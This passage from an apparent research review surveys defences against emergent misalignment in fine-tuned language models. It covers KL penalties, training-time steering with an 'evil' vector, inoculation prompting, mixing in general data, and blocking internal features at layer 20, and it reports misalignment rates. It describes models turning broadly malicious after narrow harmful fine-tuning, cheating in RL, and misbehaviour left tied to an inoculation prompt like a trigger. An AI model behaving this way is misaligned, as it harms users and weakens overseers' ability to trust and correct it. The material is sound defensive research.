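|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Adding an "evil" vector during training | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Adding 5% general data, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
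| Adding 5% general data, specially selected | 1.5% | 52.4% | 0.8% | 21.7% |

Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

KL divergence was the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*, so penalising it is a natural defence. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training data, so it hindered learning of the narrow task as well as the side effects. In a test where familiar arithmetic symbols changed their meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in post-training data. It therefore seems to hinder learning more when the new task more directly contradicts what the model would otherwise do.

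**Steering during training.** Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during training can prevent evil behaviour afterwards. Suppose the training answers require an activation of 5 in the evil direction. If researchers add 5 during training, the weights don't have to change in that direction, and the model behaves normally once the addition stops. If they subtract 5 instead, the weights have to supply 10, and the finished model behaves worse than it would have without steering. Nadaf cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this reasoning, in which steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

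Adding the evil vector during training worked badly with RL. Ordinary RL raised a Qwen model with three billion weights from 66% to 91% on school maths, but with the strong evil vector added, the model's score fell to 38%. The vector may have made the model's own answers too poor to learn from.

**Mixing in general data.** The last two methods in the table kept the narrow behaviour and removed most of the spread. To select examples, Kaczér and colleagues first trained several misaligned models on other subjects. They then chose harmless examples that these models predicted much worse than the original model did, and left out refusals, which tended to make the fine-tuned model incoherent. Adding more random examples also made answers less coherent, but adding more selected ones didn't.

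The result shows that a model can often give bad medical advice and still behave almost normally on other topics, so learning the narrow task doesn't require broad misalignment. It doesn't favour either account, because the added examples could be evidence that the speaker is generally well-meaning, or they could supply gradients that cancel the side effects.

**Inoculation prompting** changes the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour or explain it. Marks and colleagues compare it to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act, not to bully. If the prompt requests insecure code, writing it is evidence that the model follows instructions and no longer evidence that it is malicious. One example is the prompt in Jose and Stastny's RL experiment that called cheating acceptable.

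Inoculation prompting tests the inference account more directly than the other methods do, because the answers stay the same. Nadaf found that it weakened the first training step's push towards misaligned answers, while a scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The meaning of the prompt therefore matters, although he didn't check the behaviour of a fully trained model. Kaczér and colleagues used an inoculation prompt that described the model as an evil, malicious assistant. This roughly halved the spread from medical advice in the 7-billion-weight model and worked better in one with 32 billion.

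Another explanation is that the model still learns the bad behaviour but ties it to the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave when they see that prompt or something like it, so low rates of misbehaviour under ordinary prompts don't guarantee that the behaviour has gone. Explaining the behaviour away and tying it to a prompt may happen together.

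**Blocking internal features.** Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for features in the 20th of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They selected 20 and penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, z is the feature's activation during fine-tuning, and z₀ is its activation in the original model. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above its original level, so other changes remain free.

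A strong penalty on the 20 features reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful data. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found the features using only bad financial advice, yet penalising them also reduced misalignment in models trained on bad health, legal and career advice and on insecure code. Penalising random features had little or no effect. This transfer is some of the best evidence that different narrow datasets change behaviour through the same existing features.

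The penalty worked much less well at the final layer than at layer 20. In another test, the researchers froze all the layers after the 20th and trained without the penalty, and 38% of answers still became misaligned. Emergent misalignment can therefore occur without any change to the last 12 layers, which is further evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only changes the style of the output.

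The protection wore off when training continued for several passes through the data, even with a strong penalty and the later layers frozen. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, apparently through other features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a new set of features there that could also control the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. That blocking the first 20 features worked initially fits the elicitation view, because the model seems to use an existing mechanism for bad behaviour when one is available. The return of misalignment suggests that with longer training the model can find or build other mechanisms, as the continued-learning view predicts.
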